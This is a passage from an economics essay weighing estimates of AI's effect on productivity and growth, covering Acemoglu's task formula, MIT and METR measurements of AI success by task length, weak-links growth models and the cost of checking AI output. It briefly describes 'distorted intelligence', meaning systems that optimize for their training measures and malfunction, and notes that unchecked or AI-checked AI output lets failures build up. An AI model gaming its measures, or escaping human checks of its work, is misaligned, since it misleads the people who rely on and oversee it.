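The experiments behind the 27 percent used early models. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) measured how the savings change as models improve, using more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. He recruited them mostly through an online platform, after screening out about 90 percent of applicants, and randomly gave each of them either no AI or one of 13 language models of different ages and sizes. They did tasks from their own profession, such as revising a financial report, analyzing the results of a trial or building a project schedule. The tasks took 26 minutes on average and paid $15 each, plus another $15 if expert graders thought the work was good.

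People with any of the models earned 81 percent more base pay per minute, which is mainly a measure of speed, and their grades rose from 3.3 to 3.9 out of 7. Newer models helped more, with tasks taking about 8 percent less time for each year later a model was released.

Merali then extends this trend. A worker with AI starts out 1.81 times as productive as one without, and after five more years at 8 percent less time a year would be 1.81 ÷ 0.92⁵ = 2.75 times as productive, a gain of 175 percent. He takes this midpoint as the average for the decade and puts it into Acemoglu's formula:

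0.199 × 1.75 × 0.57 ≈ 0.20, or 20 percent

This is about thirty times Acemoglu's estimate, but much of the difference comes from two changes to the formula. Merali drops the profitable share, arguing that running a model costs almost nothing compared with a professional's wages, but this leaves out the cost of checking the output and reorganizing work around it. He also enters a productivity gain where the formula calls for a cost saving. The two are close when they are small, but someone who is 175 percent more productive needs only 64 percent less time, and a cost saving can't exceed 100 percent. Using 64 percent gives a result of about 7 percent. (Logarithms, which economists often prefer for changes this large, would give about 11 percent.) Restoring the profitable share lowers the 7 percent to 3.6 percent with Aghion and Bunel's share of 50 percent, or to 1.7 percent with Acemoglu's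 23 percent.

The 8 percent trend is also uncertain. When Merali estimated it, he treated people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so part of the trend may reflect the difference between having AI and not having it, which is already included in the 81 percent. He also tried to separate the effect of greater computing power from that of better methods, but his estimate for computing power alone could easily be due to chance.

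The time taken by tasks that required several steps with other software, such as building a schedule in a spreadsheet and emailing it, fell by about 5 percent a year, compared with almost 11 percent for analysis and writing. Merali could not distinguish the 5 percent decline from zero. These results provide little evidence about the AI agents of 2026, because his participants had only a plain chatbot that could not operate the software.

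In his most interesting result, people working alone on the analytical tasks averaged 3.5 out of 7, and people working with AI averaged about 4.3, no matter how good their model was. The best models scored above 6 without human help. People improved weak models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse. If this holds outside the experiment, a firm could gain more by letting such a model finish the task alone than by having an employee use it as an assistant, and studies of assisted workers would not measure that gain.

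Larger savings on each task would not alone change Acemoglu's conclusion much. Merali's 81 percent productivity gain corresponds to a cost saving of 45 percent. Using that figure instead of Acemoglu's 27 percent raises his estimated gain from 0.66 percent to 1.1 percent. Even if AI did all the labor for free on the 4.6 percent of tasks in his estimate, the gain would be only 2.4 percent, so a large estimate requires AI to affect many more tasks.

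### What the formula leaves out

Hulten's theorem holds for small changes. The next table compares its estimate with the exact answer in two simple economies. In one, firms need every task in fixed proportions. In the other, when a task gets cheaper, firms use just enough more of it to keep its share of their spending the same.

| | A task with 5 percent of costs gets 10 percent cheaper | Tasks with half of all costs get 90 percent cheaper |
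|---|---|---|
| Share × cost saving | 0.5 percent more output | 45 percent |
| Fixed proportions | 0.5 percent | 82 percent |
| Constant share of spending | 0.5 percent | 216 percent |

For the small change, the formula and both exact answers agree, so Acemoglu can use the formula without knowing which of the two economies is closer to the real one. For the large change, the formula falls well short of both exact answers, which differ from each other by more than a factor of two. The gain then depends on how much the tasks AI cannot do hold back the rest, which the formula does not include.

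The formula also limits how large the estimate can be. If AI did every task in the economy and reduced the cost of labor to nothing, the first three inputs would all be 100 percent, and the TFP gain would be labor's share of cost, 53.5 percent, or about 4.4 percent a year over ten years. Because the formula used this way cannot produce growth of 20 or 30 percent a year, a small result is not evidence against such growth.

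The estimate also covers only a fixed list of tasks, so it counts a cheaper way to write news articles but not a new kind of news. Acemoglu thinks new tasks could matter more than savings on old ones, and he told Lichtenberg that podcasts "massively expanded the demand for news". But he objects that the industry is mostly building AI to automate existing work. Aghion and Bunel leave out the effect of AI on research, which is potentially larger. They think it could permanently raise the growth rate, but they do not try to estimate it.

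In a newspaper column, *Don't Believe the AI Hype*, Acemoglu wrote that it is basically impossible to predict with confidence what AI will do in 20 or 30 years. He thinks the next decade is easier to predict, because most of the economic effects must come from existing technologies and improvements to them. His estimate depends more on this premise than on any of its four inputs. The premise is reasonable if a technology takes ten years to spread, since whatever affects the economy of 2034 would have to exist already, but it fails if much more capable systems appear in the meantime and firms can adopt them quickly.

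### Why Acemoglu expects slow improvement

Acemoglu's main technical reason for expecting a small gain is the difference between easy and hard tasks. An easy task has a clear measure of success, so a model can learn from many examples which answers were right. In a hard task, the right action depends on the context and nobody can score the result objectively. Diagnosing a persistent cough is hard in this sense because the doctor may never find out whether the first guess was correct. Acemoglu expects AI to save much less on hard tasks, which make up more of the remaining work as AI takes over the easy ones.

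Acemoglu also thinks people underestimate how much better than a worker a machine has to be to raise productivity much. Replacing a worker with a machine that is only slightly cheaper saves little, and the cost of fitting the machine into the firm can cancel out the saving. A technology can therefore displace many workers while adding little to productivity.

Turning a capability into a product also takes time. In *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right* (2026), Acemoglu recalls Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program that was 95 percent accurate in 1997. Consumers got little benefit from speech recognition for the next two decades because of corporate takeovers, poor choices of market and compatibility problems. He expects AI to replace less than 5 percent of work within ten years, because automating a whole job requires a reliability and generality that he considers far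 off. In April 2026 he also rejected predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that widespread automation would come within a few years, as Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects*.

Dragon is a less convincing precedent than it seems. At 95 percent accuracy, a dictation program gets one word in twenty wrong, and the user has to find every error. Speech recognition spread widely once it became more accurate and came free with phones. Adoption may have been slow mainly because 95 percent was not good enough, in which case AI could spread quickly once it is reliable enough.

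Critics mostly accept that adoption takes time, but they think AI will be able to do more than Acemoglu assumes. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on an effective altruism forum, points out that his paper describes four ways AI could raise productivity and that most other forecasters, including many academic economists, expect far larger gains. Even Moll and Imas, who doubt that double-digit growth is near, take growth of 4 to 5 percent a year as their baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. That is two or three percentage points above the old trend, and the increase is at least thirty times Acemoglu's annual figure.

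By October 2026 Acemoglu granted that current models have "impressive capabilities". *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) collects his debate with Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto. Acemoglu argued there that the labs may be producing "distorted intelligence" instead of superintelligence. By this he meant systems that optimize for the measures they were trained on and malfunction more as people demand more of them. Gans replied that a system can be both superintelligent and distorted, and that societies already manage people "with all their distortions". They were discussing safety, but Gans's point applies to productivity too. Firms get reliable work from fallible people by checking it, dividing it up and having someone answer for mistakes. They could do the same with AI wherever the checking costs less than the work.

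Acemoglu is less certain than the two decimal places in his 0.66 percent estimate suggest. When the Clark Center, which polls leading economists, asked whether AI would substantially raise growth in incomes over ten years, his comment began "Huge uncertainty." He added that the necessary applications did not exist yet and that complex organizations would need time to adopt them. Chad Syverson, on the same panel, expected substantial gains. Acemoglu's figure is a fair estimate of what the tools of 2023 would add to productivity if they stayed much as they were and firms used them on one task in twenty. Researchers can directly measure how far AI's abilities have since spread to other tasks.

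## Two measurements of how AI ability spreads across tasks

Researchers at MIT and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, have each measured how often AI succeeds at tasks of different lengths. The MIT researchers found that AI is improving steadily at short and long office tasks alike. METR found that the length of software task AI can handle grows about tenfold a year. These findings seem to conflict on whether automation comes gradually or in jumps, but both can be right because success falls much more steeply with length on METR's tasks than on MIT's.

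### MIT's rising tide

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways automation could arrive. In a crashing wave, AI goes quickly from nearly always failing at a task to nearly always succeeding, so workers who do that task get little warning. In a rising tide, AI improves by similar amounts across tasks of all lengths.

To find out which is closer to the truth, the researchers started with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalog of what people in each occupation do. They had GPT-4 select the tasks where a language model could save at least 10 percent of the time. This kept 63 percent of the catalog, and most of the tasks removed were physical work. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of the remaining tasks, each about 150 words long and with all the information needed. The results so far cover 6,648 tasks and 12,078 examples. Five models answered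 each example in up to 700 words each, out of a pool of 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

The judges were US residents with at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each estimated how long the task would take a person and rated the five answers without knowing that AI had written them. They scored each answer from 1 to 9 based on what a manager would think of it. A 1 meant the work had to be redone from scratch, and scores of 4 to 6 meant it was useful after editing. A 7 meant it was minimally sufficient without editing, an 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better than an average worker's. Across more than 60,000 ratings, 60 percent of answers scored at least 7, half scored at least 8, and 27 percent scored 9.

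When a task took ten times as long, the success rate (a score of 7 or more) fell by only about 6.6 percentage points. Newer models improved on older ones by about the same amount at every task length. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models succeeded 60 percent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70 percent of the time by the third quarter of 2025. Failure rates halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years, depending on the length of the task.

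If that pace continues, Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88 to 97 percent by 2030 at the minimally sufficient level, and 78 to 91 percent for work better than an average employee's. They regard these figures as an upper bound, because developers may not be able to keep increasing computing power as fast as they have. In a March 2026 draft based on fewer ratings (17,000), they projected 80 to 95 percent by 2029. The weak effect of task length hardly changed between the two versions.

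### METR's time horizons

METR also arranges tasks by how long they take people, but its tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can usually score the result. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and times them. It has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50 percent.

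A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can do. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

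In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour.

They used new, harder tasks because models had outgrown the old ones. METR (2026) had acknowledged in January that few of its tasks were still beyond the newest models, and in May it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. The estimates had also become imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

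The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the normal variation between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62.

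### How both can be right

Both programs fit a logistic curve, which is easiest to understand through log-odds. If AI succeeds at a task with probability p, the log-odds of success are:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

A 50 percent chance has log-odds of 0, and a 92 percent chance has log-odds of about 2.4. The formula p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts log-odds x back into a probability.

In a logistic model of this kind, each doubling of the horizon adds a fixed amount, b, to the log-odds of success on every task. A task that starts at a 50 percent success rate has log-odds of 4 × b after four doublings. If b is 0.6, the log-odds reach 2.4 and the success rate rises to 92 percent, so the task is almost fully automated. If b is 0.1, the log-odds reach only 0.4 and the success rate rises to 60 percent, a much smaller gain from the same growth in the horizon.

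Those two values are illustrations. Mertens and colleagues estimated the slope for their own data and refitted the data from METR's original 2025 paper. Their estimates convert to about 0.08 and 0.33 per doubling of task length, respectively.

| | Added to log-odds per doubling | Success after four doublings, from 50 percent | After eight doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep example | 0.6 | 92 percent | 99 percent |
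| METR's 2025 data, refitted | 0.33 | 79 percent | 93 percent |
| Flat example | 0.1 | 60 percent | 69 percent |
| MIT's workplace tasks | 0.08 | 58 percent | 66 percent |

By MIT's estimate, the length of workplace task that AI can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, faster than METR's 3.6 months, even though success rates in MIT's data rise slowly. This is because the slope in MIT's data is shallow. Success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, so a small rise in success rates greatly increases the length of task AI can do at a given rate. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates. By that measure, AI is improving faster on METR's tasks. MIT's figures imply a gain of about 0.36 in log-odds a year, while METR's doubling time, combined with the refitted slope, implies about 1.1.

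Even on METR's tasks, AI success rates rise gradually. With doublings every 3.6 months, a task on the steep example curve takes almost two and a half years to go from 8 percent success to 92 percent, or more than four years with the refitted slope. At MIT's pace, the same change would take about thirteen years.

The reason the slopes differ is less clear. Mertens and colleagues tested three technical explanations and found none sufficient. METR's data include some tasks that take only seconds, but removing the shortest ones barely flattened the curve. Judges may have misestimated how long tasks take, but their estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the gap. Combining many models in one curve could hide steeper curves for individual models, but when the researchers fitted each model separately, even the steeper curves were much flatter than METR's. Mertens and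 colleagues think the difference more likely comes from the work itself. A long programming job is often a series of steps in which one mistake ruins the result, while a report with one weak paragraph may still be good enough.

That can't be the whole explanation, because computer and mathematical jobs in MIT's data have almost the same flat slope as everything else. The format of the test probably matters too. A task that takes a person three days usually involves finding information, opening files and talking to colleagues. In MIT's version, all the information is in a short prompt and the answer fits on two pages. This removes much of what makes a long task hard, so the curve may be flat partly because the long tasks were not very long for the AI.

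### Reliability and the cost of checking

A 50 percent success rate is convenient for measuring progress, but few employers would accept it. In MIT's data, the best models never reached 80 percent on workplace tasks longer than about five minutes. METR also publishes horizons at 80 percent, but not at 99 percent, because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short. On the steep example curve, a model with a 27-hour horizon would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about eight minutes or less. The exact figure means little, since a fitted curve is least certain at its ends, but the tasks a model can sometimes complete are clearly much longer than those it can complete reliably.

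Companies' own records suggest the gap is even larger in everyday work. OpenAI published data on its coding agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

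Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares OpenAI's data with METR's trend at 80 percent reliability. He estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on METR's scale, 133 times the figure inside OpenAI, which is therefore about 12 minutes. The ratio is uncertain because Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from models' scores on other benchmarks, and because some tasks given to agents inside a company may be impossible for anyone. When he compares matching models, the ratio drops to 33, which is still too large to dismiss. If the 12 minutes and the 46 percent describe the same agents, the log-odds of success at OpenAI fall by about 0.4 each time the task doubles in length. Real research work would then have a curve about as steep as METR's, but with much shorter horizons.

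Unreliable work has to be checked, and neither program measures what that costs. Suppose a person checks everything the AI produces, catches every failure and redoes the failed tasks from scratch. The person's average time per task is then:

time per task = time to check + (failure rate × time to do the task)

For a one-hour task with 90 percent success and a ten-minute check, the person spends an average of 16 minutes instead of 60. If checking takes 50 minutes, as it might for a legal argument with many citations, the person spends 56 minutes and saves only four. Raising success to 97 percent, the top of MIT's projection for 2030, only reduces the time to 52 minutes. The large saving comes when the AI is reliable enough for the firm to stop checking most of its work.

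### Physical work and work without a right answer

In the MIT study, success rates among the larger groups of jobs range from just under 50 percent for legal work to 69 percent for installation, maintenance and repair. The study includes only the parts of a repairer's job that a model can do in writing, such as explaining a fault to a customer, so the higher rate does not mean that AI is better at physical repairs than at legal work. METR's main tasks also involve no physical work. Projections from either program therefore cover only part of the economy, and many jobs combine writing with work that a language model cannot do.

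Tasks with no checkable answer are a bigger problem for METR than for MIT. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This works best where a computer can do the scoring. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can score the answers. A computer can also score METR's usual tasks, so they may show AI where it is improving fastest. METR has also found that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

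Kinniment and colleagues added some tasks that call for judgment and found that models are improving at hard-to-score work too, but from a low base. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

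MIT's use of human judges is an advantage because most office work has no answer key. But a judge who reads a short answer can only tell whether it looks acceptable, so a plan for a difficult meeting may be rated 7 even if the meeting would go badly.

### Whether gradual change gives people time

In Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, an article from MIT's business school, Mertens says "the key point is that this gives us time" to adapt, because the change is gradual. He adds that the success rates do not measure the share of tasks that firms could or should automate today, since real employers rarely have all the relevant information ready in a prompt.

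The claim is reasonable for any single task. A worker can notice when AI's success rate on their task rises from 60 to 70 percent in 15 months, and firms' slow adoption of AI gives the worker more time. But employment can change suddenly even if AI improves gradually, because an employer who has to check all of the AI's work may save little until it is reliable enough to go unchecked.

A rising tide could also bring many tasks to that point at about the same time. In MIT's model, success rates for nearly all task lengths, from six minutes to five days, started between 44 and 67 percent. At the pace Mertens and colleagues measured, the longest tasks reach any given success rate only about two and a half years after the shortest. The success rate needed will vary by task, since a mistake in a prescription does more harm than one in a newsletter, and that would spread the change out. Still,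 Mertens and colleagues warn that moving to other text-based tasks may offer workers little protection, because AI may have become good at those too.

The window also depends on the trend continuing, and the record so far is mildly encouraging. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest METR horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after the estimate for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecast was much too conservative. METR reported 27 hours in November, although on harder tasks. That is close to her original forecast, which extended the trend, so it held up better than her reaction to one noisy measurement.

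MIT's trend has been tested less. It covers 15 months of progress by models that answered a single prompt and could not use other software. AI agents that open files, run programs and correct their own mistakes could improve at long tasks in ways that single-prompt tests would miss, and automated AI research could speed up progress. The study is good evidence that chatbots improved gradually at written work up to 2025, but weaker evidence that workers will have until 2030 to prepare.

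## The Jones and Tonetti model of tasks that hold back growth

Even if AI's success rates on office work jumped, output might not. Most products require many tasks, and a firm that gets some of them done for free still has to wait and pay for the others, which Charles Jones calls weak links. In a talk summarized by Conversable Economist, he gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because a seal failed. He also notes that a desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but the person using it is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

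This is the main economic argument against a sudden leap in growth. The arithmetic is sound, and it makes explosive growth from automating office work alone very unlikely. The argument is much weaker once machines can also do the last remaining tasks.

### Why automation has not raised growth so far

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of a process that has run for at least 200 years, from the spinning jenny to the computer chip. (The other Jones is the economist Benjamin Jones.) They begin with a task model from 1998 by the economist Joseph Zeira. People do the tasks that nobody has automated, and machines do the rest. If α is the share of tasks that machines do, K the stock of machines and other capital, L the number of workers and A general efficiency, then output is:

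Y = A × K^α × L^(1 − α)

In the long run, output per person grows at g ÷ (1 − α), where g is the growth rate of A. Output per person grows faster than A because extra output pays for more machines, which produce still more output. If A grows 1 percent a year, output per person grows 1.5 percent when machines do a third of the tasks, 2 percent when they do half, and 10 percent when they do nine tenths.

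On this account, growth and the share of income that goes to the owners of capital should both have risen throughout the twentieth century, but they stayed roughly constant. Aghion and colleagues explain this with Baumol's cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described in 1967. Industries where productivity rises quickly, such as farming, shrink as a share of GDP, while those where it rises slowly, including many services, expand. The economy's growth then depends on work that is essential and hard to improve.

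Zeira's version rules this out, because a task keeps the same share of spending however cheap it gets. Aghion and colleagues let the share change. Automation raises the share of spending that goes to machines, but as machine work becomes plentiful, its price falls, which shifts spending back toward people. These two effects can balance, so growth can stay steady even when machines do almost everything.

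The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), determines how strongly spending shifts back. When the price of one task falls by 1 percent relative to another, firms use about σ percent more of it relative to the other. If σ is 1, as in Zeira's model, the extra use exactly offsets the lower price, and each task's share of spending stays the same. If σ is below 1, the share of spending shifts from the cheaper task to the scarcer one. If σ is near 0, firms need tasks in nearly fixed proportions, like wheels and car bodies.

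### What free tasks are worth

The limit that weak links set on output follows from the standard formula for combining tasks. Let Y be total output, Y₁, Y₂ and so on the amount done of each task, and a₁, a₂ and so on their weights:

Y^(−m) = a₁ × Y₁^(−m) + a₂ × Y₂^(−m) + …, where m = (1 − σ) ÷ σ

When σ is below 1, m is positive, so a task done in enormous quantity has a term close to zero. In a competitive market, each term's fraction of the total equals that task's share of spending.

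Suppose that tasks with a combined spending share s become free and unlimited. Their terms disappear, which leaves a fraction 1 − s of the original sum. Output therefore rises by a factor of (1 − s)^(−1/m), or (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ)). So far nobody has changed jobs. If the people and equipment that did the free tasks now move to the remaining ones, the amount done of each remaining task rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − s). Multiplying the two gives:

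new output ÷ old output = (1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

| Share of spending that becomes free | σ near 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.5 times | 1.8 times | 2.3 times |
| Half | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| Nine tenths | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times |
| 99 percent | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times |

The gains from partial automation are therefore limited. An AI that did half of the economy's work perfectly, at no cost, would make the economy two to four times as rich and then stop adding to growth. σ measures how much the remaining tasks hold back growth, which Acemoglu's formula leaves out.

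Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti get smaller numbers because they assume everyone stays in their old job. Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP, and they estimate that unlimited free software would make the United States about 2 percent richer at σ = 0.5. They put cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer, at a third of GDP. Making all of it free would raise output by 50 percent at σ = 0.5, or by a little under 20 percent at σ = 0.3. If the displaced workers moved to other tasks, the gains would be 125 and 78 percent respectively. The lower figures suit the first few years, before many workers have retrained. Jones and Tonetti point out that even the 50 percent gain, if it took a decade, could add about 5 percentage points a year to growth, though only for that decade.

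In the bottom rows of the table, raising the automated share from 90 to 99 percent multiplies output by 10 when σ is near 0 and by 100 when it is 0.5, so automating the last tasks raises output far more than automating the early ones. If machines take over tasks worth 5 percent of the original spending every year for 20 years, with σ near 0, growth speeds up even though the pace of automation stays constant. Output grows 5 percent in the first year and 10 percent in the tenth. It doubles in the nineteenth year, and in the twentieth no weak link is left to limit it.

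That result depends on machines automating the same number of tasks each year until none remain. If they instead automate 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year, which looks more like the history of automation, they never automate every task, and growth stays between about 2 and 4 percent a year for every σ in the table.

### Seventy years of American automation

Jones and Tonetti (2026) fitted a task model to that history in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They first circulated the paper in January, warning that its numbers would probably change, and the numbers changed in March.

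Jones and Tonetti took data on output, labor and capital from official statistics, which covered US private business from 1950 to 2023, farming over almost the same period, and four industries from 1987 to 2017. No agency records how many tasks machines do, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool do a literature search they had considered paying research assistants to do. The tool listed tasks that each sector has needed throughout the period and that a person could in principle do, such as fitting a windshield, and estimated how much of each one machines did in each decade. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, about 1.7 percent of the tasks still done by people were automated.

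They also had to assume that the tasks firms automate are, on average, ones where labor is expensive. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, like long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

Automation adds nothing to growth at the moment a firm switches from a person to a machine, because a firm switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves relative to the person. Jones and Tonetti estimate in the March version that machines' productivity at their tasks rose at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's did at theirs. They then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken over another task. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of reaching 42 percent, because machines would have become very good at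 a few tasks that cost next to nothing. At least 87 percent of TFP growth would have been lost.

These estimates are uncertain. In the January version, the gap between machines and people was 6.2 points and the growth lost without new automation was 134 percent, which implies that productivity would have fallen. A summary of a February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), puts automation's contribution to past growth at around half. A check in the March version is the most worrying. When Jones and Tonetti halve ChatGPT's automation rate, the gap in private business drops from 3.6 points to 0.1. The size of their main historical finding therefore depends on ChatGPT's estimates of what machines could do in each decade since 1950. The direction is easier to believe because, as they say, a graduate today with no computer is probably not much better at inverting a matrix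 than a graduate was in 1950.

### The simulated paths

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti assume that part of output funds research. This research produces ideas that improve machines, which then take over more tasks, including some of the research.

Jones and Tonetti run the model at two speeds. In the slow version, AI continues past automation trends, and machines across the economy improve as they have since 1950. In the fast version, all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, which improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people did. Each version has three possible outcomes: machines take over every task by some date, they never become able to do the last 3 percent of tasks, or the share of tasks done by people shrinks toward zero without reaching it.

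| | January | March | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow version: output in 2060 compared with the old trend | 19 percent higher | 13 percent higher | 15 percent higher |
| Fast version: growth in 2040 | not included | almost 10 percent | 13 percent |

In the January estimate, output on the slow path is only 4 percent above trend in 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, takes that figure as typical of what economists publish, while the heads of AI companies predict upheaval within years. Anyone who quotes the figure as a forecast is assuming that AI will automate work no faster than earlier machines did, so the figure can't be evidence that AI will be like those machines.

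In the slow version, the three endings look almost identical for 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines take over every task, and falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve, if 3 percent of tasks stay human. For the ending in between, Jones and Tonetti found in January that income would become infinite in roughly 178 years, but in March they found that growth would climb toward 19 percent a year without exploding.

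The reason is a number they call Φ (phi), which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. Above 1, growth accelerates without limit. It is roughly:

Φ ≈ (people's rate of improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth rate of output

With people improving 0.5 percent a year, an automation rate of 1.7 percent and output growth of 3 percent, Φ is 1.3 at σ = 0.5 and just under 1 at σ = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti lowered σ from 0.5 to 0.3 between the two versions, and that was enough to move the economy to the other side of the line. (Infinite income is impossible, of course. The date marks the point by which something outside the model would have to slow growth down.)

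In the March version, growth in the fast scenario starts at 4.2 percent a year, nearly twice the recent growth in US output per hour. It passes 6 percent by 2030, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. In Jones's May slides, income per person reaches about three times the old trend by 2040. But this path requires machines on building sites and in hospitals to improve as fast as computer chips have, and there is no sign of that so far.

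A different model gives a much earlier date. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if task automation advances fast enough. This is compatible with the weak-links formula, which limits the value of a given amount of automation but not the speed at which automation can proceed.

### How well anyone knows σ

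Economists have mostly estimated how easily capital as a whole replaces labor as a whole, and almost all their estimates are below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey whose preferred estimate is 0.3 and newer studies with estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. When machines get cheaper, firms can automate more tasks as well as shift between existing ones. σ measures only the shifting, so these estimates should be an upper limit on it.

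Their other evidence is about computers. A chip today has some 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If σ were above 1, computers should have taken a growing share of income as they got cheaper. Their share rose in the late 1990s, from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent, but has since fallen to 3.0 percent. This is good evidence that more computing alone doesn't make up for a shortage of everything else. It is weaker evidence about AI, because taking over new tasks raises AI's share of income while falling prices reduce it.

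Jones and Tonetti lowered σ from 0.5 in January to 0.3 in March, and *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critique by the blogger Bayesian Investor, cites 0.2 for a later version. If nobody changed jobs, free cognitive work would raise output by about 11 percent at 0.2, compared with 50 percent at 0.5. The slow path to 2060 hardly changed, because each time they also refitted the rest of the model to the same history. That path is therefore a fairly robust extrapolation from the past, but any estimate of how much a particular burst of automation would raise output could be off by a factor of four or five.

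Others think σ could be far higher. A forum post, *Comment on Barnett 2025*, describes an attempt to infer it from the pandemic, when offices suddenly moved online. GPT-4o classed about 34 percent of tasks as possible to do remotely. If AI multiplied the remote workforce by 1,000, output would rise 1.5 to 3 times with an elasticity of 0.5 and about 300 times with an elasticity of 10. The high value is hard to believe. It would mean that extra remote work could make up for a lack of in-person work such as plumbing, but the pandemic showed only that people can hold the same meetings by video.

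A value well below 1 therefore seems right for the next decade. Over a longer period, firms can redesign work to avoid a scarce task, as supermarkets did when they had customers scan their own shopping instead of waiting for robots that could do the cashier's job. Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed and count such changes as new ways of doing old tasks, so a redesign would show up in their model as faster automation.

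### Checking as the last human task

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) propose that checking AI's work is the task that will stay human longest. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can.) They argue that more computing power keeps lowering the cost of getting AI to do a task, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time and hardly falls. This would explain why chat, images and short pieces of code caught on first, since a person can judge them in seconds.

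Even if AI did an hour-long task instantly and without mistakes, a person who spent ten minutes checking each result could complete only six times as many tasks as before. But firms rarely check everything, and a factory that trusts its process inspects only a sample. A firm that checked one in 20 AI outputs would raise the limit to 120 times. Sampling works when mistakes are small and unrelated to each other, but it is a poor safeguard against a rare disaster or an error that every copy of the same model makes. Checking could therefore remain a weak link in medicine or banking long after it has stopped limiting output in advertising.

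Catalini and colleagues don't expect human checking to last either. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, so firms that automate entry-level jobs will have fewer experts later. Experts also help train their own replacements whenever they record their judgments as data. Using AI to check AI gives false confidence, because both may miss the same errors. And a firm that skips checks keeps the savings while other people bear much of the risk. Catalini and colleagues fear a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output rises sharply while the systems producing it increasingly fail to do what people wanted.

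Their case is theoretical, but it shows a problem with relying on verification to slow growth. Checking limits how much AI output is worth having, but it limits GDP only if firms refuse to sell unchecked work. If they do sell it, growth could look healthy for years while the damage builds up, and the gains would last only until someone had to pay for that damage.

### Whether robots would remove the physical weak links

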